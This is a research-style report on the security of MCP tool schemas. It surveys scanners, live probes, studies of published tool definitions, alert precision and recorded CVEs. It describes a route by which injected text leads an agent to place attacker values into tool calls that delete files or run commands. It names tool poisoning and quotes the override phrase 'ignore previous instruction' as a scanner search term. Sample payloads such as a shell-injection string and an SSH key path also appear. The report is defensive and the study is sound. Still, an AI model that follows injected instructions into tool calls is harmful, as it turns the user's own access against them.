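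Type checking does work as a security boundary when the safe inputs are the same for every caller and have a recognisable form. Suppose a tool called `search_notes` looks for a word by inserting it into a shell command. The input `budget; rm notes/*` is a valid string, but the shell would run the part after the semicolon and delete the notes. No caller needs a semicolon to search for a word, so the server can accept only letters. This blocks the attack whether the request came from Ana, Ben or an injected instruction.

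Most of the parameters attackers want, such as an email recipient, the text of a message or the choice between two notes, can have values that are correct in form but wrong for the task. Surapani and colleagues call schemas part of the *trusted computing base*, the components on which the security of the whole system depends. But they treat argument validation as only one layer among several, because judging whether a call fits its task requires information about how the agent produced the arguments.

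The reply is right about recipients and message bodies, where typing is good practice but not a security boundary. It doesn't apply to the search word. It is partly right about the file path, since the pattern keeps calls inside the `notes` folder but doesn't limit which notes they can reach. In each case the check must run on the server, or at some other point that every call passes through, because a check in Ana's client doesn't affect calls that an attacker sends from his own.

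`run_shell_command` exists to run any command, so any constraint on its string would defeat its purpose. A developer whose users need only three commands can replace it with three tools that take no parameters. An injected instruction could still trigger one of the three at the wrong moment, but it could no longer supply its own command.

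## Surveys of published tool definitions, and the scanners that read them

A loose schema can leave a server exposed. To find out how common loose schemas are, researchers collect tool definitions from public servers and check them with software. Much of this work uses static scans, which examine definitions, configuration or source code without calling any tool.

### How a static scan works

A scanner can't get the tool definitions it needs from the official MCP registry, a public directory where developers list their servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026. None contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them.

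The scanner can instead connect to a server and ask for its tools, as a host would. For a local server, this means running a stranger's code. Reading the source code avoids that risk, but the scanner then has to recognise all the ways developers define tools. According to the documentation of mcp-triage, an open-source scanner, it missed every tool defined in a Python dictionary because it didn't recognise `description` inside quotation marks.

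The scanner walks through a tool definition's input schema recursively from the root, visiting each property, the properties inside nested objects, and the schemas for array items. It also has to follow `$ref`, which points to another part of the schema, and keywords such as `oneOf`, which lists alternatives. A scanner that skips one of these branches can miss a parameter that accepts any value.

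Along the way it flags:

- a tool with no input schema
- a property with no type
- a path, command or web address typed as a bare string
- a string, number or array with no limit on its length or size
- an object that permits extra properties

A scanner that flags bare strings holding paths has to guess what each string is for, because a path and a nickname have the same type in JSON Schema. It relies on parameter names such as `path` or `cmd`, or on the description. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026), a framework for testing MCP servers, calls a schema overly permissive if a high-risk parameter, such as a recipient or web address, is a free-form field without other controls. Its checker needs a separate label for each risky parameter because the schema shows which fields are free-form but not which are high-risk. If a scanner looks only at names, renaming `path` to `item` may make the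 warning disappear.

Finally, the scanner gives each finding a severity, based on the judgement of whoever wrote the rule. *require-tool-schema*, a rule for the JavaScript code checker ESLint, rates a missing schema as high severity, although its recommended setting produces only a warning. Its documentation scores the defect on CVSS, a ten-point scale of vulnerability severity, as 7.0 in one place and 7.5 in a sample error message.

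### Scanning the four versions of `read_note`

The table shows the result of running these checks by hand on the four versions of Ana's file tool.

| Version | Findings | Number of findings | Reasonable severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No schema | Missing schema | 1 | High |
| Any object | Extra properties permitted | 1 | High |
| Bare string | Path typed as a bare string; no maximum length; extra properties permitted | 3 | High |
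| Pattern | No maximum length | 1 | Low |

Three versions deserve a high rating because each lets a call name any file that Ana's account can open. The version with the pattern still produces a finding because a file name could be thousands of letters long, but a long name inside the `notes` folder is a much smaller problem.

The number of findings is a poor guide to how loose a schema is. The bare-string version has the most findings only because it declares a parameter for the scanner to examine. Deleting the declaration of `path` would reduce its findings from three to one but make the schema looser. A survey that adds up findings could therefore rate a server with empty schemas as better than one with partly typed schemas.

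Scanners also disagree about schemas that allow extra properties only because they don't set `additionalProperties`. According to its documentation, mcp-triage looks for schemas that explicitly set `additionalProperties` to `true`, so its rules would apparently pass both the any-object and bare-string versions. lintai's *Anthropic strict schema* rule warns when any object in the schema omits `"additionalProperties": false`. The rule applies only to tools in Anthropic's strict format, but it would flag both versions if Ana's tool used that format. *require-tool-schema* would catch only the version without a schema. Its documentation lists overly permissive schemas as something it doesn't detect.

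### Wholly missing schemas are rare

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) provides the best evidence on missing schemas because its sample was random. Afsar drew 400 servers from the 7,258 active ones in the official registry that run on the user's machine and come from npm, a public repository of JavaScript packages. A program tried to start each server once, without supplying credentials or fixing anything broken, and then requested its list of tools.

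Only 195 servers started successfully; 150 failed the opening handshake, 53 needed credentials and two packages were unavailable. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a missing schema, an invalid type or a malformed list of properties.

This result is less precise than the number of tools suggests, because one server alone offered 300 of them and a developer who gets one schema right probably gets the others right too. Counting servers is safer. If 1.5% of working servers had a faulty schema, a random sample of 194 servers with tools would have about a 5% chance of including no faulty ones. The true share of faulty servers among servers of this kind is therefore probably below about 1.5%.

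Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, reached a similar result with a different sample. They searched GitHub, ranked the results by stars, and screened them by hand until they had 100 MCP servers. They then connected to each server and collected 1,856 tool definitions in total, each of which had an input schema.

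This is probably because MCP requires an input schema and frameworks such as FastMCP generate one automatically. But a framework can copy only what the developer declared. If the developer declares `path` only as a string, the generated schema won't restrict it to the `notes` folder. Automatic generation can therefore eliminate missing schemas while producing many bare strings.

The optional parts of a definition are much less common. Only 234 (12.6%) of the tools that Shi and colleagues collected had an output schema. Only 7.00% of tool descriptions contained security guidance, such as a warning about misuse or a limit on who may use the tool.

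In Afsar's random sample, 58.8% of the tools had no annotations. Of the 194 servers with tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. A missing annotation is not necessarily dangerous if the host applies MCP's cautious default.

Afsar also tested 24 reference and popular servers chosen by hand. Only 41.5% of their tools lacked annotations, and Afsar concluded that hand-picked samples make the ecosystem look better than it is. But 82.5% of the tools in the popular projects that Shi and colleagues studied had no annotations, which doesn't fit this explanation. The disagreement shows that a rate from one group of servers may not hold for another. It doesn't show whether popularity helps or hurts, because the samples came from different places and probably different months.

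### How many parameters have real constraints?

Nearly all published tools seem to have a schema, so how much those schemas restrict input matters more than whether they exist. Both surveys would count `{"type": "object"}` as a schema, and neither reports how many parameters have a pattern, an `enum` or a maximum length. No published survey of MCP servers appears to have measured this.

The dataset in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) is larger, with 367,174 tools from five registries. Its records list parameter names but not their types or limits, so it can't show whether a pattern restricts a parameter such as `path`.

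*Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of advertising in MCP servers, found 98,542 remote servers listing 1,179,788 tools in November 2026. The researchers used a language model to generate valid arguments from the input schemas of 463,551 of these tools, so they had the data to count schema constraints on a large scale. The surveys by Afsar and by Shi and colleagues cover 4,622 tools between them, equal to about 0.4% of that total.

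The closest measurement is of ordinary web interfaces. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,501 public documents written in OpenAPI, a format for describing what a web service accepts. The table gives the results for 721,320 parameters.

| Constraint | Share of parameters |
| --- | --- |
| List of allowed values (`enum`) | 7.5% |
| Pattern or format | 6.6% |
| Numeric limit | 1.1% |
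| Any of these | 15.2% |

Some of the other 84.8% still restrict what they accept. A true-or-false parameter allows only two values and needs no further constraint, and the study doesn't count limits on string length as constraints. It does count `format`, though validators may ignore it.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to MCP. Li and colleagues repeated the count on 1,966 parameters in the catalogue of Monid, a service through which agents can call many companies' interfaces, and found an `enum` on 13.1%. This might mean people write tighter schemas when they expect agents to use them. But the catalogue is from one company, and the researchers disclose that they are affiliated with it.

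A small audit suggests that bare strings are common even in MCP's own example servers. In *I Audited 7 Official MCP Servers*, manja316 ran a scanner on seven of them and found string parameters with no pattern, `enum` or maximum length in six. The Git server had 18. The scanner still gave every server at least 85 points out of 100, including 95 for a database server that accepts unconstrained SQL queries. The post is weak evidence because it doesn't give the total number of parameters, and its summary lists two B grades while its table shows one.

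### Constraints that exist only in prose

Shi and colleagues found that the parameter descriptions of 77.21% of tools included constraints such as input requirements, but only 1.83% contained explicit security restrictions. The survey doesn't report how often the schema also enforced the constraints in the descriptions.

A description can influence the model, but a validator can't enforce it. If the description of `path` limits it to files in the notes folder but the schema requires only a string, a call for Ana's login key still passes validation.

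*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that tool descriptions in 3,449 of them, about 32%, explained parameters incorrectly.

Li and colleagues found that a constraint in prose also makes mistakes harder to notice. In one service that searches for people by job, the seniority value `vp` returned 28,417 results, while `vice_president` returned none and no error, because the schema described the field only as a string. They then sent deliberately altered values to live services from 27 companies. The call produced an error in all 111 cases where the schema contained a constraint that software could check, but 44 of the 61 cases where the constraint was only in prose failed without an error.

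Monid's validator caught 110 of those 111 errors before the request reached the service provider. This supports putting constraints in schemas, since a validator can enforce them without knowing anything else about the service. But the tests covered the kinds of mistakes that models make, and an attacker would choose a value that the schema accepts.

### What source code adds

A definition can't show what a tool does with its arguments, so some researchers download the server's code to find out. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. They built a program, MCPInspect, and ran it on servers from four of the registries. Almost all of these servers linked to public code on GitHub.

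MCPInspect works in several steps:

1. It checks that the link to the server works and downloads the code.
2. It runs Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky operations, such as running an argument as a command.
3. It converts each Python, JavaScript or TypeScript file into a syntax tree, a structured form of the code, and looks for the places where the developer registers tools.
4. It follows the files and functions that each tool uses, and checks whether any of Semgrep's findings lie inside them.
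5. It searches the tools' descriptions for suspicious phrases, such as variations on "ignore previous instruction", and for labels such as `<important>` that draw a model's attention.

In one server it flagged, a tool passed the argument `vegalite_specification` to Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code. A scan of the tool's definition could at most have shown that the argument was loosely constrained, as arguments are in many harmless tools.

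MCPInspect flagged 833 servers with vulnerable code and 18 with suspicious descriptions. Li and Gao checked 41 of the vulnerable servers by hand and confirmed 37. Most of the suspicious descriptions came from demonstrations, including a server that its author made vulnerable for teaching.

The percentages that Li and Gao give for vulnerable servers are misleading because they divide the number of vulnerable servers by the number of tools that MCPInspect extracted. The 4.44% for the registry mcp.so is 377 servers divided by 8,484 tools, and the 1.2% for MCP Store is 151 servers divided by 12,541 tools. Since one server can have many tools, the share of vulnerable servers could be considerably higher. Some links also led to the same code, so the total of 833 may count some servers more than once.

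Kraishan recovered many more definitions, 69,027 in all, from the source code of 4,238 repositories. But the scan looked for eight categories of problems, which included hidden instructions, exposed credentials and servers that anyone on the network can reach, but not loose schemas. It found at least one problem in 15.2% of the 14,353 servers it covered, a figure that includes many false alarms.

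Source code can also show that a tool is safer than its schema suggests. Shi and colleagues describe a tool called `webpage-to-markdown` that takes a web address as a plain string. After someone reported that the tool could fetch private pages, a contributor added code to reject private network addresses. A scan of the definition would give the same warning before and after this change.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026), which analysed 39,884 code repositories of MCP servers, describes three common ways developers make such tools safer. They pass arguments to a program separately instead of inserting them into a shell command, compare the input with a list of permitted values, or work out where a path really leads before opening the file. A developer could put the list of permitted values in the schema as an `enum`, but the other two measures exist only in the code. Even an accurate count of loose schemas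 would therefore overstate the number of unsafe tools.

### What the samples leave out

| How researchers chose the tools | Survey | What the sample misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw of local npm servers | Afsar | Remote servers, Python packages, servers that need credentials or fail to start |
| Popular projects on GitHub | Shi and colleagues | Little-known servers, and projects that generate tool definitions while running |
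| Requests to remote servers without logging in | *Ads for Agents* | Servers that list their tools only after login |
| Source code from registry links | Li and Gao; Kraishan | Servers with private or deleted code, and tools that the extraction program can't recognise |
| Public descriptions of web interfaces | Li and colleagues | MCP tool definitions |

The most important gap in these surveys is servers that require a login. These are more likely to hold someone's email, files or payment details, so a loose schema there could do more harm than on a public weather server. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports that many of the most popular MCP servers require authorization, which hampered its automated survey. Researchers could fill part of the gap by creating test accounts, but this would be slow for thousands of services.

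Leaving out tools that a program generates at runtime could also bias the results. If a company's OpenAPI document lacks constraints, the tools that a server generates from it may lack them too. The sample of popular projects would then make schemas look stricter than they are. Li and Gao have a similar problem, because MCPInspect can't extract tools that a developer adds in a loop.

Afsar's survey sampled servers at random, which avoided a bias toward well-known ones, but the sample can represent only the list it came from. Local npm servers made up 35.1% of the official registry in mid-July 2026 and 30.7% in late August, while remote servers grew quickly. The survey also weights all tools equally, regardless of how much they are used, so it can't show how often an agent encounters a loose schema.

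Finally, servers change after a scan. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network addresses. Because the registry doesn't store tool definitions, its history can't show how many of those servers also loosened a schema or added a tool.

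## Tests of running servers, and how far to trust the alerts

A scanner that only reads tool definitions can't detect whether the server's code enforces them. A live probe tests this by sending requests to a running server and checking the responses. It can also find configuration faults that tool definitions wouldn't reveal, such as a missing login requirement.

### How a live probe works

MCProbe, an open-source testing program, is a simple example. According to its documentation, Glama's *MCProbe*, it works in four steps:

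1. It connects to the server as an ordinary client and requests the list of tools.
2. It uses each tool's input schema to write one valid call and at least three faulty ones.
3. It sends the calls and sorts the responses.
4. It combines the results into a score out of 100.

A faulty call can end in a clean rejection, where the tool returns an error; a silent acceptance, where the tool returns an ordinary result; or a crash, where the call fails altogether or the connection closes.

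The table shows four kinds of faulty call to the version of `read_note` that has a pattern. The last column gives a harmless reason why a server might accept each one.

| Fault | Arguments | Harmless reason to accept them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing argument | `{}` | The code opens the latest note by default |
| Wrong type | `{"path": ["notes/monday.txt"]}` | The code takes the first item of a list |
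| Value not allowed | `{"path": "notes/Monday.txt"}` | The code ignores capital letters |
| Undeclared argument | `{"path": "notes/monday.txt", "colour": "red"}` | The code ignores `colour` |

MCProbe sends a disallowed value only if the schema lists the permitted values or fixes a single one. Its documentation doesn't mention patterns, so it apparently wouldn't test the pattern that is the only constraint stopping calls from reaching Ana's login key.

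A live probe actually runs a server's tools, so even a valid call may send an email or delete a file. By default, MCProbe skips any tool that the server labels destructive, which makes a default run safe on other people's servers, according to its documentation. That claim is too strong, because MCProbe would apparently still call the many tools that have no annotations, which MCP treats as possibly destructive by default.

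### Why silent acceptance is not yet a vulnerability

The four faulty calls all lie outside *A*, the set of inputs the schema accepts. If the server acts on any of them, then *E*, the set of inputs its code will act on, extends beyond *A*, so the server doesn't fully enforce its schema. This is a vulnerability only if some of the extra inputs also lie outside *S*, the set of safe inputs.

The alerts often don't indicate privilege escalation. One of MCProbe's examples is a division tool that returns "not a number" when it receives text. This bug could mislead a model, but it gives nobody new permissions. If `read_note` still obeyed its old `delete` option, however, an undeclared argument could destroy Ana's notes. MCProbe would probably miss this, because it adds an argument with a made-up name, and that name would have to be `delete`.

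Silently accepting an argument doesn't always violate the schema. The bare-string version of `read_note` permits extra properties, so a server can ignore `colour` and still comply. According to its documentation, MCProbe nevertheless counts any normal reply to an undeclared argument as a failure.

Clean rejections can mislead as well. A server that validates nothing will still return an error if the path it receives leads to no file, and the probe will count that error as a rejection. A server with the bare-string schema could also reject every missing path and every number, get a perfect score for error handling, and still return `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa`, since that path is a valid string. To find this kind of flaw, a tester has to send well-formed inputs that an attacker might choose and look for evidence that they worked.

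### A scan of servers on the public internet

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers in this way in July 2026. Padilla, an independent security researcher, first used a program called Petrel to collect addresses from eleven sources:

- public logs of website certificates
- the code and package sites GitHub, Hugging Face, npm and PyPI
- the MCP directories Smithery, glama.ai and pulsemcp.com
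- the internet-scanning services Censys, FOFA and Shodan

Petrel then attempted the MCP handshake at each address and counted a server as confirmed if it replied correctly. Padilla ran it four times.

| Date | Candidate addresses | Confirmed servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 July | not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

After Padilla removed duplicates, 640 servers remained. A second program, Corvus, tested 414 of them. Of its 34 test modules, 13 examine definitions and other metadata and 21 interact with the server. Some modules send malformed messages and check whether the error reveals internal details. Others submit text that a database or shell might treat as a command, or try to make a tool that fetches web pages fetch an internal address. One requests the tool list twice, 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and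 compares the two. Padilla didn't run the denial-of-service modules on live servers.

Corvus gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100. Padilla manually reviewed the findings that scored 70 or more and identified 68 reportable vulnerabilities. The table shows how many servers triggered each type of alert, except authentication alerts, which are discussed below.

| Type of alert | Servers (of 414) |
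| --- | --- |
| Accepts malformed protocol messages | 52 |
| Tool poisoning | 47 |
| Command injection | 38 |
| Schema bypass | 31 |
| Fetches internal addresses on request | 29 |
| Accepts manipulated resource identifiers | 24 |
| Prompt injection through results | 22 |
| Exposes tokens | 18 |
| Supply-chain weaknesses | 14 |

The schema-bypass alerts are the most closely related to untyped connections. They flag missing, malformed, or confusingly nested schemas that let a caller reach code without validation. Corvus raised them on 31 servers, or 7.5%, and rated none of the alerts above medium severity. Padilla adds these servers to those that accept malformed messages and gets 83, but a server can be in both groups, so 83 is an upper limit.

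The table counts alerts, and its rows add up to 275, about four times the number of vulnerabilities that Padilla confirmed. Some real weaknesses are too minor to report, so this ratio isn't a false-alarm rate. Padilla advises readers to treat the counts as estimates.

### What Padilla's percentages measure

Padilla's best-known figure is that 91.8% of the audited servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth. Servers that require an API key or a fixed token also count as lacking OAuth, so this is not the share of servers that anyone can use. A more informative figure comes from the run of 21 July, in which 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (23%) let callers use tools without credentials.

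The way Padilla chose servers also inflates the 91.8%. Servers that answered Petrel with an authentication error stayed on the candidate list but weren't tested, so the sample contains few servers that require a login. Padilla cites an earlier scan of 7,973 servers by Zhou and colleagues, which also found that most lacked OAuth credentials, so the general pattern may well hold. But the exact percentage applies only to the servers that Corvus could test.

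Padilla also reports 687 "tool instances" that expose shell execution without access controls. This figure counts tools rather than servers, across all 640 confirmed servers, including those that Corvus didn't audit. Padilla identified the tools from names and descriptions such as `run_command`, and from schemas with parameters that appeared to feed a shell. Some may run commands only inside a disposable sandbox, where an attacker would gain little. The tools seem concentrated on relatively few servers, since Padilla describes the servers rated critical as those with unauthenticated shell execution, and no run found more than 41 of them.

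As with `run_shell_command`, a better schema would not help much here. It is more useful to control who can call these tools and what their commands can reach.

Padilla reports that 193 of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July (41.6%) were gone three days later. But this is a single comparison between two runs, and the earlier runs suggest that Petrel's counts are unstable. Between 18 and 21 July the number of candidates rose by 13%, while confirmed servers more than tripled. Either hundreds of servers appeared in three days or Petrel became better at confirming them. If Petrel's ability to confirm servers varies this much, some of the 193 may have been running but unconfirmed on 24 July. Padilla's explanation, that many are short-lived deployments on shared hosting platforms, is plausible but doesn't rule this out.

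The 68 vulnerabilities could affect at most 68 of the 414 servers, or 16.4%, and fewer if some servers had several. The 414 are also not a random sample of MCP servers. Censys counted more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints in May 2026, about 33 times as many as Padilla confirmed, and the study did not cover local servers.

### How Padilla confirmed the vulnerabilities

For findings rated critical or high, Padilla built a separate demonstration and ran it on the live server, avoiding retrieving real data where possible. Three published cases show that the resulting evidence varies in strength.

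One server's document search tool inserted the caller's search text directly into a database query. When Padilla sent text that would change the meaning of the query, the response became much larger than normal. This is good evidence that the database ran the text as part of the query, because the larger response is hard to explain otherwise.

Another server had a tool that fetched any web address. Padilla used it to request the internal address from which cloud machines obtain their credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request, and Padilla concluded that the server could reach the credentials. This evidence is weaker, since a firewall that silently drops a request can also cause a long delay. The delay suggests the server tried to connect, which is already a flaw, but it doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained credentials. The maintainer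 fixed the tool by limiting it to a list of approved sites.

The third server inserted a caller's text into the instructions for its own language model. Padilla's added instructions appeared word for word in the model's replies, which shows that the text reached the model. However, repeating instructions is weaker evidence of control than following them.

All three attacks used ordinary strings, which a basic type check would have accepted. Padilla presents the flaws as ones that source code analysis alone would miss. That is doubtful for the database flaw, because programs that trace data through source code routinely look for untrusted text reaching a database query. Live testing adds evidence that the flaw exists in the version people are running.

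Padilla alone wrote both programs, devised the ten categories of vulnerability that Corvus tests for, and decided which alerts were real. Padilla acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias and says that work to measure each module's accuracy is still under way. Other researchers can check only some of the results so far, because 49 of the 68 security advisories were still under embargo when Padilla wrote. Anyone who repeats the scan will also have to change the method, because Petrel recognises servers by the MCP handshake, which the maintainers removed from the protocol four days after Padilla's last run.

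### How many alerts are real?

Chen, An and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of scanners so far in *Rethinking MCP Security*. They built MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 distinct MCP servers, and got more than 37,288 of them running well enough to test. Public code often needs repairs before it will start, so they used a group of AI agents to set up each server, diagnose failures and try again. They then checked that the servers answered real MCP requests.

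Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky. But when Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also gave inconsistent results, so a server's rating could depend on which scanner a user chose.

One server can trigger many alerts, and a server with ten alerts has a real problem even if nine are false. These results therefore don't mean that fewer than half of the servers had a real problem. The results also show that a "risky" label provides almost no information when nearly every server receives one.

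The accuracy of Kraishan's source code scan depends on the type of alert. Kraishan checked 42 alerts of each type by hand to measure precision, the share of alerts that are correct.

| Type of alert | Correct (of 42) | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software dependency without a fixed version | 39 | 93% |
| Caller's token forwarded to another service | 33 | 79% |
| Server exposed without authentication | 30 | 71% |
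| Web address fetched without validation | 30 | 71% |
| Passwords or keys handled insecurely | 16 | 38% |
| Overly broad permissions | 10 | 24% |
| Command injection | 7 | 17% |

The scanner did well on questions that a single line of text can answer, such as whether a developer pinned a dependency to a specific version, but badly on those that depend on what happens to a value later. For example, a line that starts a shell looks dangerous but is harmless if the command is always the same and the caller's input never reaches it. Similarly, AppSec Santa observes that mcp-audit, a scanner that reads configuration files, raises fewer false alarms than one that matches patterns, because it can detect a missing login directly from the configuration.

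False alarms distort estimates of how common each problem is. Kraishan's scanner reported command injection on 1.06% of servers, but correcting for false alarms lowers the figure to 0.18%. The same correction lowers the share for all high-severity problems together from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

56% of the alerts that Kraishan checked were correct. This figure gives every type of alert equal weight, although exposed servers were about nine times as common in the results as command injection. Weighting each type by the number of servers it affected gives a precision of about 68%. A scanner's measured precision therefore depends on which alerts the researchers sample, and this also applies to the result from Chen and colleagues. Kraishan did all the checking alone, and counting undecidable cases as false alarms lowered the measured precision.

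A scanner can improve its precision by following the data further. Li and Gao's program ignored risky code outside the functions that a tool uses, and its alerts were correct for 90% of the flagged servers that they checked by hand.

Language models also raise many false alarms when they search for flaws. For *Hunt Them All*, researchers at the security company Trend Micro had an AI agent search the source code of about 19,000 MCP servers, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent based on the same model removed obvious hallucinations, which left just over 15,000. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to an agent based on a different model, which judged 438 to be real. They reviewed those 438 by hand and confirmed 93, a precision of 21.2%, according to ThreatCluster's repost of the study.

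The repost also gives a true-positive rate of about 4% for the whole process (93 of 2,287 alerts). That rate is correct only if all 1,849 alerts that the last agent discarded were false, but the researchers describe reviewing only the 438 it kept. If some of the discarded alerts were real vulnerabilities, the true rate is higher.

### Why a decent scanner can raise mostly false alarms

Even an accurate scanner produces many false alarms when the flaw it looks for is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 10,000 tools (2%) are vulnerable to command injection, and that a scanner flags 90% of the vulnerable tools and 10% of the safe ones.

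| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alerts are correct, a precision of 15.5%. In general, if *p* is the share of tools that are vulnerable, *d* the share of vulnerable tools that the scanner flags, and *f* the share of safe tools that it flags, then:

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

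If 20% of the tools were vulnerable, the same scanner would have a precision of 69%. Since developers can't change how common a flaw is, they have to improve the scanner to raise its precision. In the original example, catching every vulnerable tool would raise precision only from 15.5% to 17%, because the 980 false alarms would remain. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise precision to 65%.

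A follow-up test can also raise precision. Suppose a live probe confirms 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. That would leave 162 true alerts and 98 false ones, a precision of 62%. This calculation assumes that the probe doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the scanner. Two agents based on the same language model, like the first two in Trend Micro's study, may well share mistakes.

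The problem gets worse when a scanner runs many checks and labels a server risky if any of them raises an alert. With 30 independent checks that each have a 10% false-alarm rate, a safe server has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of passing them all, so about 96% of safe servers would be labeled risky. False alarms could accumulate this way in real scanners, which may help explain why they flagged nearly all the servers in MCPZoo.

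### What a clean scan misses

In the invented example, only 20 of the 8,840 tools without an alert are vulnerable. A clean result is therefore reassuring about accidental flaws, but not about a server whose author wants to avoid detection. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested this case with 120 generated malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected four of them, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions. The scanner has since changed hands, so the current version may do better. The result still shows that a clean scan can mean little when the scanner looks mainly at descriptions and the attack is somewhere else.

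A server can also change after a scan. Ana's employer might approve `read_note` while its schema has a pattern, and the developer might later replace the pattern with a bare string to support more file names. The module in Corvus that compares two tool lists would catch this change only if it happened during the test.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how fast entries in the official MCP registry change. The 120 snapshots, taken from 30 April to 28 July 2026, covered 19,099 servers. Within 30 days, the registry entry had changed for 11.9% of servers, and the description had changed for 3.3%. Among the servers that appeared in enough snapshots to judge, 75.2% had entries that never changed.

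The median daily rate of change was about 1.5%, which would suggest that 36% of entries change within a month if a different server changed each time. The measured figure is only a third of that because the same servers change repeatedly. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes.

Rescanning only the servers that had changed most in the past would have missed most of the later changes. Bharti ranked servers by their earlier changes and checked which ones changed later. The top 5% included only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed. Few servers had changed their descriptions before, so past changes gave little basis for ranking the rest. The ranking also couldn't include servers that hadn't yet joined the registry, which made up roughly half of the servers whose descriptions later changed.

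Bharti instead recommends storing a hash (a short code that changes whenever the text does) of the text the scanner judged. If the hash no longer matches, the scanner should check the server again. Bharti's own scanner lacked this check, and 747 of its 18,543 verdicts (4.03%) were for descriptions no longer in the registry. About half of these were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry.

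None of these figures measures how often schemas change, because the registry doesn't store schemas. The description in Bharti's study is only a summary of at most 100 characters, so a server whose developer loosened the schema of `read_note` could still count among the 75.2% that never changed. A client could apply Bharti's method to live definitions by storing a hash of each complete tool definition and checking it whenever it requested the tool list. The server's code could still change while the definition stayed the same.

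Kraishan's comparison of registry versions also found that 370 of the servers compared (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name, a change that a client could miss. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. A scan of the old host provides no evidence about the new one.

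Finally, a scan without credentials can miss a server's most powerful tools, because MCP lets servers list only the tools that a caller's permissions allow. MCProbe can log in if the tester supplies a key, but it sends the key to the server with every request, and its documentation warns testers to do this only with servers they trust. The servers that most need testing are often ones that nobody has reason to trust yet. For these, a tester can use a test account that holds no real data.

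Testing whether a server keeps its users apart requires at least two accounts. Suppose the notes server correctly requires a login but never checks who owns a note. A probe logged in as Ana would open her notes normally and detect no problem. To find the flaw, the tester also needs to log in as Ben and request a note that only Ana may read. The path and token would be valid and Ben may use the tool, so the tester has to know that the note isn't Ben's to recognize that the server should have refused the request.

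## Recorded vulnerabilities

An alert becomes a recorded vulnerability when someone traces it to a specific flaw in a specific program and reports it. The main public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw an identifier such as CVE-2025-5276. Many of the records on MCP servers describe flaws that allow the same short route to privilege escalation:

1. An attacker writes instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page.
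2. The model follows them and puts the attacker's value into an argument of a tool call.
3. The server passes the argument to a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or running a command.
4. The operating system checks only what the server's account may do, and carries out the operation.

The attacker needs no account on the machine. If the operation itself does the damage, for example by deleting a file, the attacker doesn't need a second tool either.

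### Two datasets from similar searches

He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE catalogue for records disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026 that mention "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol". The search returned 119 results, most of them irrelevant because the abbreviation has other meanings in fields such as chip packaging and healthcare. Removing duplicates and reserved or rejected entries left 108. The researchers then dropped 72 that didn't mention MCP in connection with AI, eight that mentioned it only in passing, and four with incomplete or unconfirmed information, which left 24 records.

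Shi and colleagues searched the US National Vulnerability Database, which republishes CVE records with added analysis, up to the same month. They got 116 results and kept 35 that concerned open-source MCP servers. They also read 147 issue reports from the 100 GitHub projects in their survey of tool definitions and found 18 more flaws, for a total of 53 in 45 servers.

| | He and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
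| --- | --- | --- |
| Software covered | Servers, clients and SDKs | Open-source servers |
| Command injection | 7 | 27 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the intended folder) | 5 | 9 |
| Other code execution | 4 | 2 |
| Unauthorized access | 2 | 6 |
| DNS rebinding (a website reaching a local server by redirecting its own domain name) | 2 | 4 |
| Requests to internal addresses | – | 3 |
| SQL injection | – | 2 |
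| Other | 4 | – |
| Total | 24 | 53 |

Shi and colleagues classify 43 of the 53 flaws in their dataset (81.13%) as taint-style. They found that 40 flaws take effect when the model calls a tool, and the other 13 when the server registers its tools. They don't report how many taint-style flaws take effect when a tool is called, but at least 30 must, because at most 13 of the 43 can take effect at registration. The four-step route therefore fits more than half of the dataset.

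He and colleagues trace 18 of the 24 flaws they examine to insufficient input validation, but not all of these fit the route. They label eight of the 18 as server flaws, seven as client flaws and three as SDK flaws. One of the client flaws is in Orval, a program that can generate MCP code from an OpenAPI document. The harmful text was in a summary field of the document, and a developer who generated code from it could run the attacker's commands without any model or tool call.

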